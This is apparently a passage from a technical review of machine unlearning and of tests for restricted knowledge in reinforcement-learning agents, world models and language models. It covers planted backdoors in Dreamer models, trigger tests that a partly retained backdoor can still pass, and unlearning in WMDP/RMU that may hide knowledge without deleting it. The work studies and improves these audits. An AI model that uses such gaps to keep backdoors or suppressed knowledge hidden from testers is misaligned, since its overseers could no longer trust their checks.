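Researchers still disagree about whether an agent that has forgotten something should do badly or should match an agent that never learned it. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both standards for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The formal goal is for the agent to behave as if it had trained without the deleted recordings, but the paper interprets forgetting as worse performance in the states that those recordings contain.

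To audit a deletion, they train copies of the original agent further and count the deletion as successful if the edited agent's estimated rewards differ enough from those of the copies. By this measure, their method removed 94.8% of the chosen recordings on average. But the copies are exposed agents, so an edited agent can differ from all of them without resembling a never-exposed one, as the reversed-loss agent in the table does.

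Two studies similarly score forgetting by distance from the earlier behaviour. *VLA-Forget* (2026), which covers robot policies that take images and written instructions, measures how far accuracy on the forgotten data falls from its original level and treats a larger fall as better. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives agents a better score the less closely their new action sequences match the forgotten ones. Both scores can keep improving after an agent has passed the level of a never-exposed control.

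*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) sets the stricter standard. In its setting, a system learns from a series of users, one per episode. Deleting a user must leave the same probability distribution over policies and stored statistics as if a neutral dummy had taken that user's place from the start. This requirement also covers indirect effects. An accidental visit to room 10 may change where a robot explores next, and therefore which permitted data it collects, so deleting only the recording of the visit would not meet the standard.

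The algorithm limits how much any single episode can change the result, and a number ρ sets that limit. The expected computation for deletion is a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation for retraining, where T is the number of episodes. With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, that is about 30%. Lowering ρ reduces the computation for deletion, but it requires more noise during training and worsens the guaranteed performance. The proof covers only problems with a finite table of states and actions, which excludes robots that learn from camera images.

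Another way to match a never-exposed agent is to go back to a point before the exposure. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) does this for the running state of language-model agents. The agent's history is identical to that of a never-exposed twin until the unwanted item arrives, so only the later part needs replaying. If the item arrives at step 80 of a 100-step session, the system keeps at most the first 80 steps and reruns the rest without the item. Designers could try something similar with a robot by saving copies of its network throughout training, but they would have to know when it first learned anything about room 10, and retraining a network takes much more work than replaying a session.

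Even an exact method removes only the data it is asked to remove. If 50 episodes passed through room 10 and the designers delete one, the robot can still learn the layout from the other 49. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that retraining from scratch can fail when a copy of the deleted data stays in the training set, and they built near-copies that automatic duplicate checks miss. A control trained on such a set would still be exposed to the restricted information, so it could not serve as a never-exposed control.

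## Questioning a goal-directed agent about its environment

The genetic search for a floor plan works from one fixed policy, which many plans can fit. If an agent accepts new goals, a tester can choose goals whose best course of action depends on a single fact about the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of such goals must have learned how its environment works. It also gives an algorithm that recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices alone, without further training. Success on restricted goals therefore implies that the agent has the knowledge, but an agent that fails on them may still have it.

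### Goals, depth and failure rate

The agents in the proof have a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action based on the history so far and the current goal. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these in a fixed order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal is a set of alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

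Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is to repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair will probably fail, the robot should look for the engineer. An observer who sees what a competent robot does first can therefore infer which plan is more likely to work.

The failure rate δ measures competence. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 60% of the time.

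The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes the state and can reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities with a known limit on the error.

### Recovering one probability

Suppose the table in room 10 slides on 30% of pushes, and the tester wants to find out what the robot has learned about it. The tester gives the robot a goal with two options, both of which involve pushing the table ten times and returning to the starting position after each push. If the robot's first action is to turn left, it succeeds only if the table slides at most k times. If its first action is to turn right, it succeeds only if the table slides more than k times. The robot can't change how often the table slides, so it does best by choosing the option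 that is more likely to succeed.

| k | Chance of at most k slides | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The tester starts at k = 0 and raises k until the robot turns left. An optimal robot turns left at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. (The published pseudocode subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which would give 0.25.) The tester can recover the whole world model by repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome.

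A less competent robot may choose the less likely option. With δ = 0.1, it would still have to switch at k = 3. With δ = 0.5, it could first turn left at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4.

The algorithm uses only the robot's first action, so the tester can stop each trial there. The robot never has to enter room 10, and the test gives it no new experience of the room. This is an advantage over measuring savings, which requires teaching the robot the restricted content.

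### The error bound and rare events

Theorem 1 limits how far the recovered probability P̂ can be from the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals.

A depth of n = 101 allows 50 attempts, because each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This is a worst-case figure, but a robot with this δ would have to switch at exactly k = 25, which gives an estimate of 0.5, equal to P.

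When P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015. The tester would get an estimate of zero, which is within the guarantee because the bound is larger than P. The chance of no slides in 50 pushes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so an optimal robot turns left even at k = 0. For any P below about 1.4%, all 51 choices are the same as they would be if the table were bolted to the floor (P = 0).

Richens and colleagues also conclude from the bound that an imperfect or short-horizon agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions. The test can therefore fail to reveal rare restricted transitions, either because the robot doesn't know about them or because it knows about them but makes the same choices as a robot that doesn't. If the restricted fact is that a mixture produces a toxic by-product in one run out of a hundred, a tester who uses 50 attempts will find no sign of it in either case.

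The tester could ask about more attempts. An optimal robot would choose differently for P = 0.01 and P = 0 once the goal involved 69 attempts. Guaranteeing an error of at most half of P would require the robot to keep its failure rate within δ = 0.1 at a depth of about 881. Such a goal is easy to pose, but few agents are likely to be that reliable over hundreds of sub-goals.

### What the experiments recovered

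Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Their environment had 20 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Each agent learned a world model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and used it to choose its actions. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, not to their world models. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

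| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agents had more experience, but going beyond a depth of 50 helped little. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own imperfect knowledge of the environment. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 observations of each state-action pair, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average.

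Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so Theorem 1 provided no guarantee for any of the agents. The algorithm still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for testers, since real agents will also fail at some goals.

But this was an easy case, because the agents had explicit world models and chose whichever option their model made more likely. The researchers already knew there was a model to find. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm would work on a large neural network whose planning is unreliable. The averages also don't separate common transitions from rare ones, and an average error of 0.031 is about three times as large as a 1% probability.

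*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves an error bound for goals of this simpler kind. This bound shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the bound in Theorem 1. But these goals are less informative about rare events. An optimal agent prefers a run of 50 failures to a single success whenever P is below about 0.056, and the method then estimates P as zero. Distinguishing P = 0.01 from zero would take 459 attempts, not 69.

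### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals they can reach with their next action. A tester can't use such an agent's policy to bound a transition probability any more tightly than between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose every action in an environment has the same effect. Any policy is then optimal, whether the table slides on 1% of pushes or on 99%, so the tester can't rule out either probability by looking at the policy. The tester can infer from the agent's choices that no other action was more likely to produce the desired outcome, but not how likely that outcome was. Goals with repeated attempts avoid this problem because the tester can vary the number of successes required.

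The theorem limits only what a tester can learn from the policy, so a robot with a myopic policy could still have an accurate world model of room 10 elsewhere in the system.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and observes the full state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below one half. An agent that picks left or right by coin flip is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best policy, so it can have a failure rate of one half without knowing anything. Below that limit, the error with N attempts is at most

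√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1 / N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.12 when P = 0.5 and about 0.05 when P = 0.01. The second figure is nearly five times P, so randomised agents make rare transitions even harder to test for.

More surprisingly, the bound extends to partial observability, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to find its way around, because if it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually reach the table and push it the required number of times. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It needs knowledge only for the first choice, when it has to decide which option is more likely.

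This result depends on stating goals in terms of what actually happens in the environment. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) is more cautious about partial observability. Environments with different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour on all composite goals up to a given depth, so good performance doesn't by itself reveal the transition probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that an agent with good average performance needs a memory that separates situations with clearly different futures. This weaker conclusion is safer to rely on for a robot whose designers judge success from camera images.

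Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over many goals. The average is more realistic, but it gives little assurance about a small restricted region. If transitions in room 10 make up 1% of the total, a robot could be completely wrong about all of them and add no more than 0.01 to the average error. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions "never tested by the goals".

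### What success implies

If the robot succeeds on deep goals about room 10, the tester can conclude that its policy contains information about how the room behaves. This holds even if the robot isn't competent everywhere, because the proof of Theorem 1 uses only a small set of goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

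Designers therefore can't always get the performance they want from an agent while keeping it ignorant of part of its environment. For example, a robot that reliably completes long tasks involving the table in room 10 must have learned how the table behaves, except for events too rare to affect its success.

To find out whether the information came from room 10, the tester should give the same goals to a control agent that was never exposed to the room, and choose transitions that work differently there than in the rest of the building.

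Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show how to check one transition at a time. They first prove that the original assumption is too strong for many agents. If a deterministic agent isn't optimal and bases its choices only on the goal and the current state, it can't keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth. Their method uses either-or goals to find a range for the transition's probability, then certifies the transition if the true value lies in that range. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed error for a certified transition is about 0.044 when P = 0.5 and about 0.013 when P = 0.01. The tester has to know the true probability beforehand, and designers may not know it if they have chosen not to study the restricted content.

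Lu and colleagues also prove that a tester can't reliably use an agent's behaviour to reconstruct the true dynamics outside the certified transitions. They note that an agent can often succeed even if its model is completely wrong about parts of the environment that don't affect its goals. A masked region may well be one of those parts.

### What failure or refusal leaves open

If the robot fails at every goal involving room 10, Theorem 1 no longer applies, because it assumes a failure rate below 1. The robot may know nothing about the room, or it may know the room well but plan badly, misunderstand the goal or refuse to go there. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore underestimate what an agent knows, and that probing may find knowledge their method misses.

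A masked bonus makes this kind of failure more likely, because the robot will have had little practice with goals in room 10. Designers might also train it to reject such goals. If it stays still in response to every question about the table, it chooses neither option, so the tester can't estimate a probability from its choices.

A fixed habit is worse because a tester can mistake it for an answer. Suppose the door to room 10 is on the right, and the robot has learned to turn left whenever a goal mentions that room. It turns left at k = 0, so the algorithm returns an estimate of zero. The tester might report that the robot believes the table never slides, when its choices had nothing to do with the table. The certification method has the same weakness for rare events. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, a robot that always turned left would be certified for any probability up to about 0.022. If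 the true value were 0.01, the estimate of 0.0098 would look nearly exact.

The tester can detect a habit of always turning left by swapping the two turns, so that left now means "more than k slides". A robot with this habit would then appear to believe that the table slides every time, which contradicts its earlier choices. The tester should also ask about a table in a permitted room. If the robot can't handle either-or goals there, its answers about room 10 are uninformative. If it handles them well there but gives contradictory answers about room 10, the tester has learned that it treats room 10 differently, but not how much it knows about it.

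### Knowledge that the policy doesn't use

The policy and the world model can also contain different knowledge. Zhu describes world modelling and policy learning as distinct but closely related capabilities that a single network may combine. In the masked robot they are separate, so questioning a policy trained only on goals in rooms 1 to 9 might reveal nothing about room 10, even if the world model predicted that room accurately.

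This problem didn't arise in the experiments of Richens and colleagues because their agents used the world model for every choice. To test the masked robot properly, the tester would have to make the robot plan with its world model or train a new policy on that model, as in the test with an added reward.

Even an agent without a separate world model can contain more knowledge than its training goals required. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn Q-values, the estimates of future reward for each action. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts the guess until it is consistent with the agent's Q-values. This requires access to the Q-values and the reward rules, but not to the environment.

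One of their agents controlled Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. The researchers extracted a world model from its Q-values and trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at making the arm reach chosen angular velocities, although the original agent had trained on only four goals, all of which concerned the arm's position.

The result suggests that leaving restricted goals out of training may not stop an agent from gaining the knowledge needed to achieve them. But the arm's position and velocity are closely linked, so learning to control one requires learning a lot about the other. The furniture in room 10 may have no such link with the rest of the building. Letcher and colleagues didn't withhold any part of the environment, so their experiment can't show how much an agent would learn about a region it seldom visited.

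P-learning can also return a model that the agent never learned. In a maze with a single goal, Q-values show how far each square is from the goal, but may not distinguish squares at the same distance. Several world models then fit the Q-values equally well, and the one P-learning returns depends on its initial guess. If a tester started from an accurate map of room 10, the method might leave parts of that map unchanged and make the agent seem to know them. Starting from several guesses would show which parts of the result came from the agent.

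## Removing dynamics from the Dreamer world model

Designers who find restricted content in a world model may prefer to edit the model rather than retrain it. This is harder when the model has a memory, because one restricted step can affect its computations for hundreds of permitted steps afterwards. In *ADE*, a preprint dated November 2026, He and Zhang edited Dreamer world models and tested the results in three ways. They had planted the faults themselves and had also trained models without them, so their results show how well both the edits and the tests work.

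### What Dreamer carries from one step to the next

Dreamer is the agent that Plan2Explore competed against. Its third version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The design of its world model comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, who split the model's internal state into two parts. One part, z, is a random sample, which lets the model represent several possible futures. The other, h, is a memory with no randomness of its own:

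x_t = ψ(W · [z_t; a_t] + b)

h_{t+1} = GRU(h_t, x_t)

Here a_t is the action, W and b are learned weights, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that combines the old memory with the new input. Hafner and colleagues added h because a model with only the random part had trouble keeping information for more than a few steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Dreamer infers z from both the current observation and h, so the memory also influences z.

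Suppose one number in h keeps 90% of its value at each step, and a restricted observation raises it by 1. Twenty steps later, 0.12 of that increase remains. If designers delete the restricted step from the training targets but still run the model through the whole recording, every later h contains a trace of the restricted observation. Any layer they refit to those states will learn from contaminated inputs.

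He and Zhang deal with this by widening the deletion to the "context closure", which consists of the chosen steps and all later steps until the episode ends or the memory resets. If a robot spends steps 301 to 310 of a 1,000-step episode in room 10, the closure covers the last 700 steps, of which 690 are permitted. The model then recomputes its states from the last clean point before the visit. The closure doesn't extend to later episodes, so it would miss any effect of the visit on what the robot chose to explore the next day.

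### Planted faults and the Oracle

The experiments used three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with a million recorded steps of normal movement for each. He and Zhang added one of four faults to the recordings:

- a state-action backdoor, in which an extreme sensor reading (the trigger) followed by one particular action reverses the body's velocity and lowers the reward
- a reward backdoor, in which the trigger adds 100 to the reward
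- recordings made with a tenth of the normal friction
- recordings made with twice the normal body mass and inertia

The state-action backdoor took up only 4,000 steps, split into 2,000 short segments. Half of the segments showed the reversal, and the other half showed the trigger followed by normal movement.

For each body and each of three seeds, they trained a model on only the clean recordings. This model, which they call the Oracle, is the never-exposed control. They call the model trained on all the recordings the Origin, but "contaminated model" is clearer here.

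Their editing method, Analytical Dynamics Excision (ADE), requires no further training. During the original training, the designers store running totals for each layer they may later want to edit: the number of inputs, their sum and the sum of their products. Subtracting the closure's totals gives the totals for the permitted data, even if the designers have since thrown those recordings away. ADE uses these totals to calculate three kinds of edit:

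- Mode A removes the response to input patterns that are strong in the faulty data and almost absent from the permitted data.
- Mode B adjusts the layers that predict reward and the next state towards what the permitted data alone would have produced.
- Mode C weakens up to three patterns in the memory that are unusually strong in the faulty data.

After each group of edits, the model runs through the closure again so the next edit uses corrected states. ADE changes about 34% of the model's parameters. It took 4 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for five passes of fine-tuning on clean data.

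The experiments provide less evidence for the context closure than for the edits. The faults were in separate recordings added to the clean ones, and all one million clean steps stayed in the permitted set. The closure therefore never had to cut into a permitted episode, as it would after a visit to room 10. Removing Mode C also made almost no difference to the state-action backdoor on Hopper, perhaps because two-step segments leave little time for a trace to build up in memory.

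### Three layers of tests

The first layer compares single-step predictions with the Oracle's. At each step, the tester squares the differences between the two models' predictions of the next observation and reward, scales them and averages them. The score, which He and Zhang call normalized dynamics alignment, is

NDA = ½ · (average gap on permitted data + average gap on faulty data)

A score of 0 means perfect agreement with one particular Oracle. A second Oracle trained with a different seed would not score exactly 0, and the preprint doesn't report the gap between Oracles. That gap would show which scores are too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

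A model can predict single steps well and still drift over a longer sequence. Hafner and colleagues point out that the best one-step model of limited capacity isn't generally the best one for many steps. In the second layer, the model therefore predicts 50 steps ahead without new observations, from 256 permitted starts and 256 starts in the faulty data. The tester compares these predictions with what the simulator would have done under normal physics, so this layer measures accuracy rather than similarity to the Oracle.

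The third layer tests what someone could do with the model. For planning, the model ranks 32 action sequences at each start, and the tester correlates its ranking with the true one. For the trigger test, the tester counts how many of 64 trigger starts make the model predict a velocity in the opposite direction to the true velocity. For control, the tester trains a policy inside the model and then runs it in the normal simulator.

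### When five methods pass the trigger test

He and Zhang compared ADE with seven other methods. On HalfCheetah's state-action backdoor, five of the eight methods scored 0.000 on the trigger test, the same as the Oracle.

| Model | Trigger test | Single-step error (NDA) | Planning correlation | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.6720 | 34.02 |
| Contaminated | 1.000 | 6.1680 | 0.4485 | 34.53 |
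| ADE | 0.000 | 0.1000 | 0.6132 | 36.33 |
| Fine-tuning, five passes | 0.000 | 0.1433 | 0.3748 | 24.44 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.000 | 0.2411 | 0.4506 | 24.43 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.000 | 0.2520 | 0.2727 | 11.71 |
| Synaptic dampening | 0.000 | 0.5690 | 0.3354 | 25.33 |

Negative preference optimization trains the model away from its predictions on the faulty data, and synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for that data. The trigger test alone does not distinguish these five edits, although their single-step errors differ by a factor of more than five and three of them left the model worse at planning than it was with the backdoor. A sixth method, null-space projection, failed the trigger test at about 6% of starts but had a higher planning correlation (0.5176) than four of the five methods that passed.

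The trigger test is this coarse partly because it checks only the direction of the predicted velocity. Suppose the true velocity is v and an edited model still gives the backdoor a weight of w. Its prediction is then

(1 − w) · v + w · (−v) = (1 − 2w) · v

This points in the correct direction whenever w is below 0.5, so a model could keep 40% of the backdoor's effect and still score 0.000.

We can roughly estimate how much might remain. If a model's whole single-step gap came from the backdoor, w would be about the square root of the ratio of its error to the contaminated model's error. This gives 0.13 for ADE and 0.30 for synaptic dampening, and both would pass the test. These are upper-end guesses, since some of the gap surely comes from other changes.

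On Walker2d, the Oracle scored 0.078, or 5 of the 64 starts, in every run. It had never trained on the backdoor, so these must be ordinary prediction errors, probably at moments when the body was hardly moving and a small mistake could change the sign. ADE scored 0.083, or 16 reversals over the three runs compared with the Oracle's 15. Without the Oracle for comparison, a tester might have reported that some of the backdoor had survived. Null-space projection's lower score of 0.052 doesn't mean that it removed more of the backdoor, because a model that never learned the backdoor already scored 0.078.

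The way He and Zhang chose settings for the rival methods also weakens the comparison. For every task, they tried eight to ten settings of each method and kept the one with the lowest single-step error, but a different setting might have led to better planning. Designers with a real restricted subject usually couldn't choose settings this way, because it requires an Oracle, and if they had one, they could deploy it.

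### Tests that miss an active backdoor

The contaminated models are planted positive controls, meaning they were deliberately given known, harmless content to measure how often a test misses it. The table below gives scores for the state-action backdoor, with the contaminated model's first and the Oracle's second. The control scores are for policies trained from trigger starts.

| Test | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
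|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger test | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.906 / 0.078 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| 50-step error, trigger starts | 0.8585 / 0.3362 | 0.5767 / 0.5595 | 0.3957 / 2.2617 |
| Planning correlation | 0.4485 / 0.6720 | 0.6655 / 0.8549 | 0.4461 / 0.6729 |
| Control score | 38.16 / 38.92 | 12.66 / 53.04 | 32.72 / 36.49 |

The control score clearly shows the backdoor on Walker2d but barely shows it on HalfCheetah, even though the contaminated HalfCheetah model reverses the velocity at every trigger start. A good control score on HalfCheetah after an edit is therefore not evidence that the edit worked. The same is true of a good result on the 50-step test on Walker2d.

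On Hopper, the 50-step test gives the reverse of the expected result: the contaminated model is far more accurate than the Oracle. The likely reason is that the contaminated model trained on segments showing normal movement after the trigger, while the Oracle had never received such an extreme reading. High accuracy here is a sign of exposure. ADE's error was 0.2104, the lowest of any method, which makes it a good simulator but takes it even further from the never-exposed control. (It may have got there by ignoring the trigger, which wouldn't require any knowledge of what follows it.)

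### Residue or damage

An edited model can differ from the Oracle because some of the fault remains or because the edit broke something else. The combined scores don't distinguish between these causes. Planning correlation is the harmonic mean of the correlation at permitted starts and the correlation at faulty ones. If one is 0.8 and the other is 0.3, the score is 0.44 regardless of which is lower, although a low correlation at faulty starts suggests residue and a low correlation at permitted starts suggests damage. The single-step error has the same problem because it averages over permitted and faulty data.

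Still, some of the HalfCheetah results point to damage. After one pass of fine-tuning, planning correlation fell to 0.2727, below the contaminated model's 0.4485. A leftover piece of the backdoor shouldn't do more harm than the whole backdoor. The control score from normal starts, where the trigger plays no part, also fell, from 34.53 to 11.71. He and Zhang likewise blame distorted dynamics. But the same model's 50-step error from permitted starts was 0.1836, lower than the Oracle's 0.2384, so a tester who checked only that score would have found no damage.

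The tester could help separate the two explanations with a sham edit, applying the same procedure to an Oracle, which has no backdoor to remove. If fine-tuning lowered the Oracle's planning correlation as much as the contaminated model's, damage would explain the loss.

The altered-physics results are more relevant to a restricted room than the backdoors are. The trigger was an extreme reading, six standard deviations from normal, so Mode A could remove it without affecting much else. Heavy and normal bodies pass through mostly the same positions, just as the table in room 10 looks like tables elsewhere. For these faults, He and Zhang use a closed-loop index, based on the model's single-step errors in the altered and normal simulators:

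index = (altered error − normal error) / (altered error + normal error)

A model that had never encountered the altered physics should have a clearly positive index. With doubled mass, ADE raised HalfCheetah's index from 0.05 to 0.85, close to the Oracle's 0.86. On Hopper, the index rose from −0.06 to only 0.33, compared with 0.60 for the Oracle. The Hopper Oracle's error was about four times as large with the heavy body as with the normal one, while the edited model's error was only about twice as large.

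That gap looks like residue, because the edited model predicts a heavy body relatively better than it should. Damage to its predictions for the normal body would also lower the index, but its 50-step error from permitted starts (0.1090) was about the same as the Oracle's (0.1038). However, the edit raised the single-step error from 0.0220 to 0.0292, which is further from the Oracle's, and the combined score doesn't show whether this happened on permitted or altered data.

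### No probe and no relearning test

He and Zhang conclude that ADE "eradicates" the backdoors. Neither the main text nor the nine appendices include a trained probe of the hidden state or a test of how fast the edited model relearns the fault, so the results can't rule out suppression.

One of their own experiments gives reason to suspect this. When they left out Mode A on Hopper but kept Modes B and C, the trigger test returned to 1.000. The rest of the model still contained the reversal, which reappeared once the trigger's signal could reach it. In the full method, Mode A may mainly be blocking that signal. The experiment isn't conclusive, because Mode A also edits the layer that reconstructs observations. A tester could copy the memory state that the trigger produces in the contaminated model into the edited one and check whether the predicted velocity reverses.

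Relearning has exposed this kind of problem before. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined models that scored low on a trigger test after a clean-up. A few passes of retraining on backdoored examples restored the backdoor in most of them, while models that never had it stayed resistant. The same comparison between an ADE-edited model and an Oracle would take little compute because these models are small.

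The tests may also be too similar to the data used for the edit. The single-step layer appears to score the same backdoor segments from which ADE calculated its changes, and no test uses a weaker trigger or a different sensor. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows why this matters, using language models that had learned invented facts. Edited models that agreed well with a retrained reference on the original wording still predicted paraphrases much better than a model that had never learned the facts. The average difference was 2.82 nats, a unit of log-probability. Retraining the reference itself moved 90% of its scores on individual facts by no more than 0.93 nats, so the difference was too large to attribute to retraining noise.

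### How far the results carry over

Three seeds are too few for most of the comparisons. Negative preference optimization had a planning correlation of 0.4506 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 0.2145 between runs. A 95% interval for its true average extends about 0.53 in each direction and includes the Oracle's score. The test on DreamerV3 used a single seed and only Hopper. ADE removed both backdoors in that test. With doubled mass, however, it raised the closed-loop index only from −0.169 to 0.000, while the Oracle scored 0.464.

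He and Zhang also chose faults that they could detect. They reduced friction to a tenth of normal because, on two of the bodies, reducing it to a half or a fifth didn't produce a clear enough difference between the contaminated model and the Oracle. A restricted fact with an equally mild effect could have gone unnoticed both before and after the edit.

The models received joint positions and speeds, not images, and ADE leaves the network that encodes observations unchanged. If a camera robot's encoder had learned to recognise the furniture in room 10, ADE wouldn't remove that knowledge. ADE also needs a list of the faulty steps. The researchers had one because they had planted the faults, but designers may not know when a robot looked through the window.

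Finally, the models learned from fixed recordings, so the experiments couldn't test how well the edits work when restricted content has influenced what a curious agent records in later episodes.

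## Fine-tuning language models that had seemed to forget

He and Zhang left open whether their edited world models had lost the planted faults or had only stopped showing them. Researchers have studied the same question in language models by training an edited model a little further and checking whether the missing knowledge comes back. It often does, sometimes after training on unrelated text.

A language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a large enough collection picks up facts that its developers would rather it didn't have. Retraining from scratch without the documents that contain those facts is expensive, so some developers use machine unlearning on the finished model. They train it to do badly on a forget set, which covers the restricted subject, and to do as well as before on a retain set of other text.

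### The WMDP questions and the RMU method

Many of these studies use the multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The 4,157 questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They are a proxy because they cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. The researchers kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions for a private check. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

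Later papers cite the same work as the source of a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It changes the internal state that the model computes at one layer. In the definition given by *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the state for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds the state for other text where it was. The loss, averaged over texts, is

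L = ‖h(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the state in the model under training, h₀ is the state in the original model, and x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The random direction is u, c sets the size of the push, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

One version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and uses a different direction, computed by comparing the model's states for a prompt about a novice and a prompt about an expert. In that version, unlearning lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security.

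Li and colleagues then looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes at every layer on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance in both subjects. They also ran an automatic search for prompts that would make a larger edited model answer one question from each subject. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took the probe results as a sign that the method doesn't merely hide the knowledge.

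But RMU could defeat a probe without removing anything. It trains the model to produce nearly the same state for all text on the subject, and if two questions lead to the same state, no probe of that state can tell their answers apart. The weights in other layers may still hold both answers. (CUT shifts the states instead of merging them, so there the differences might only be harder to read.)

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that unlearning hides knowledge rather than deleting it. The researchers used a variant that adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state, and tried directions associated with truthfulness, positive sentiment, refusal and naming capital cities. Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to between 26.5% and 28.2% with these four, and to about 26% with a random direction. The scores are similar partly because the researchers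 tuned the strength of the push for each direction. Still, a push towards naming capitals seems more likely to interfere with the use of facts about viruses than to delete them. The researchers accept that their variants may only mask the knowledge.

### What carries over to agents

None of these models had a curiosity bonus or explored anything, but they are fairly similar to masked agents in one respect. A world model predicts the next observation much as a language model predicts the next piece of text, and IRIS uses the same type of network. Both store what they learn in weights that training adjusts a little at a time, and training that changes a system's behaviour can leave much of that knowledge intact. If knowledge survives deliberate attempts to remove it from a language model, it is likely to survive in a masked agent too, because a mask doesn't remove any knowledge.

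The analogy is weaker for amounts. A language model may have encountered a subject thousands of times in training before anyone tried to make it forget, whereas the robot may have entered room 10 five times. The robot also hasn't been trained to suppress what it has learned. Recovery figures from language models therefore can't be used to predict how much a robot would retain, or how much of it further training would recover.

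Language models also suit the test better because many facts about the world are independent of each other, whereas one part of a room is easier to predict from another. A robot that learns the left half of room 10 may guess that the right half has matching curtains, even if it has never been inside. A fair test would need details that nobody could infer, such as the contents of 50 drawers, each holding one of four objects at random. The tester could train the robot on 40 drawers and ask about the other ten. A robot with no knowledge of those ten would still get five or more right about 8% of the time by guessing, so even this test would need more drawers or more robots.

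### Training on some facts and testing on others

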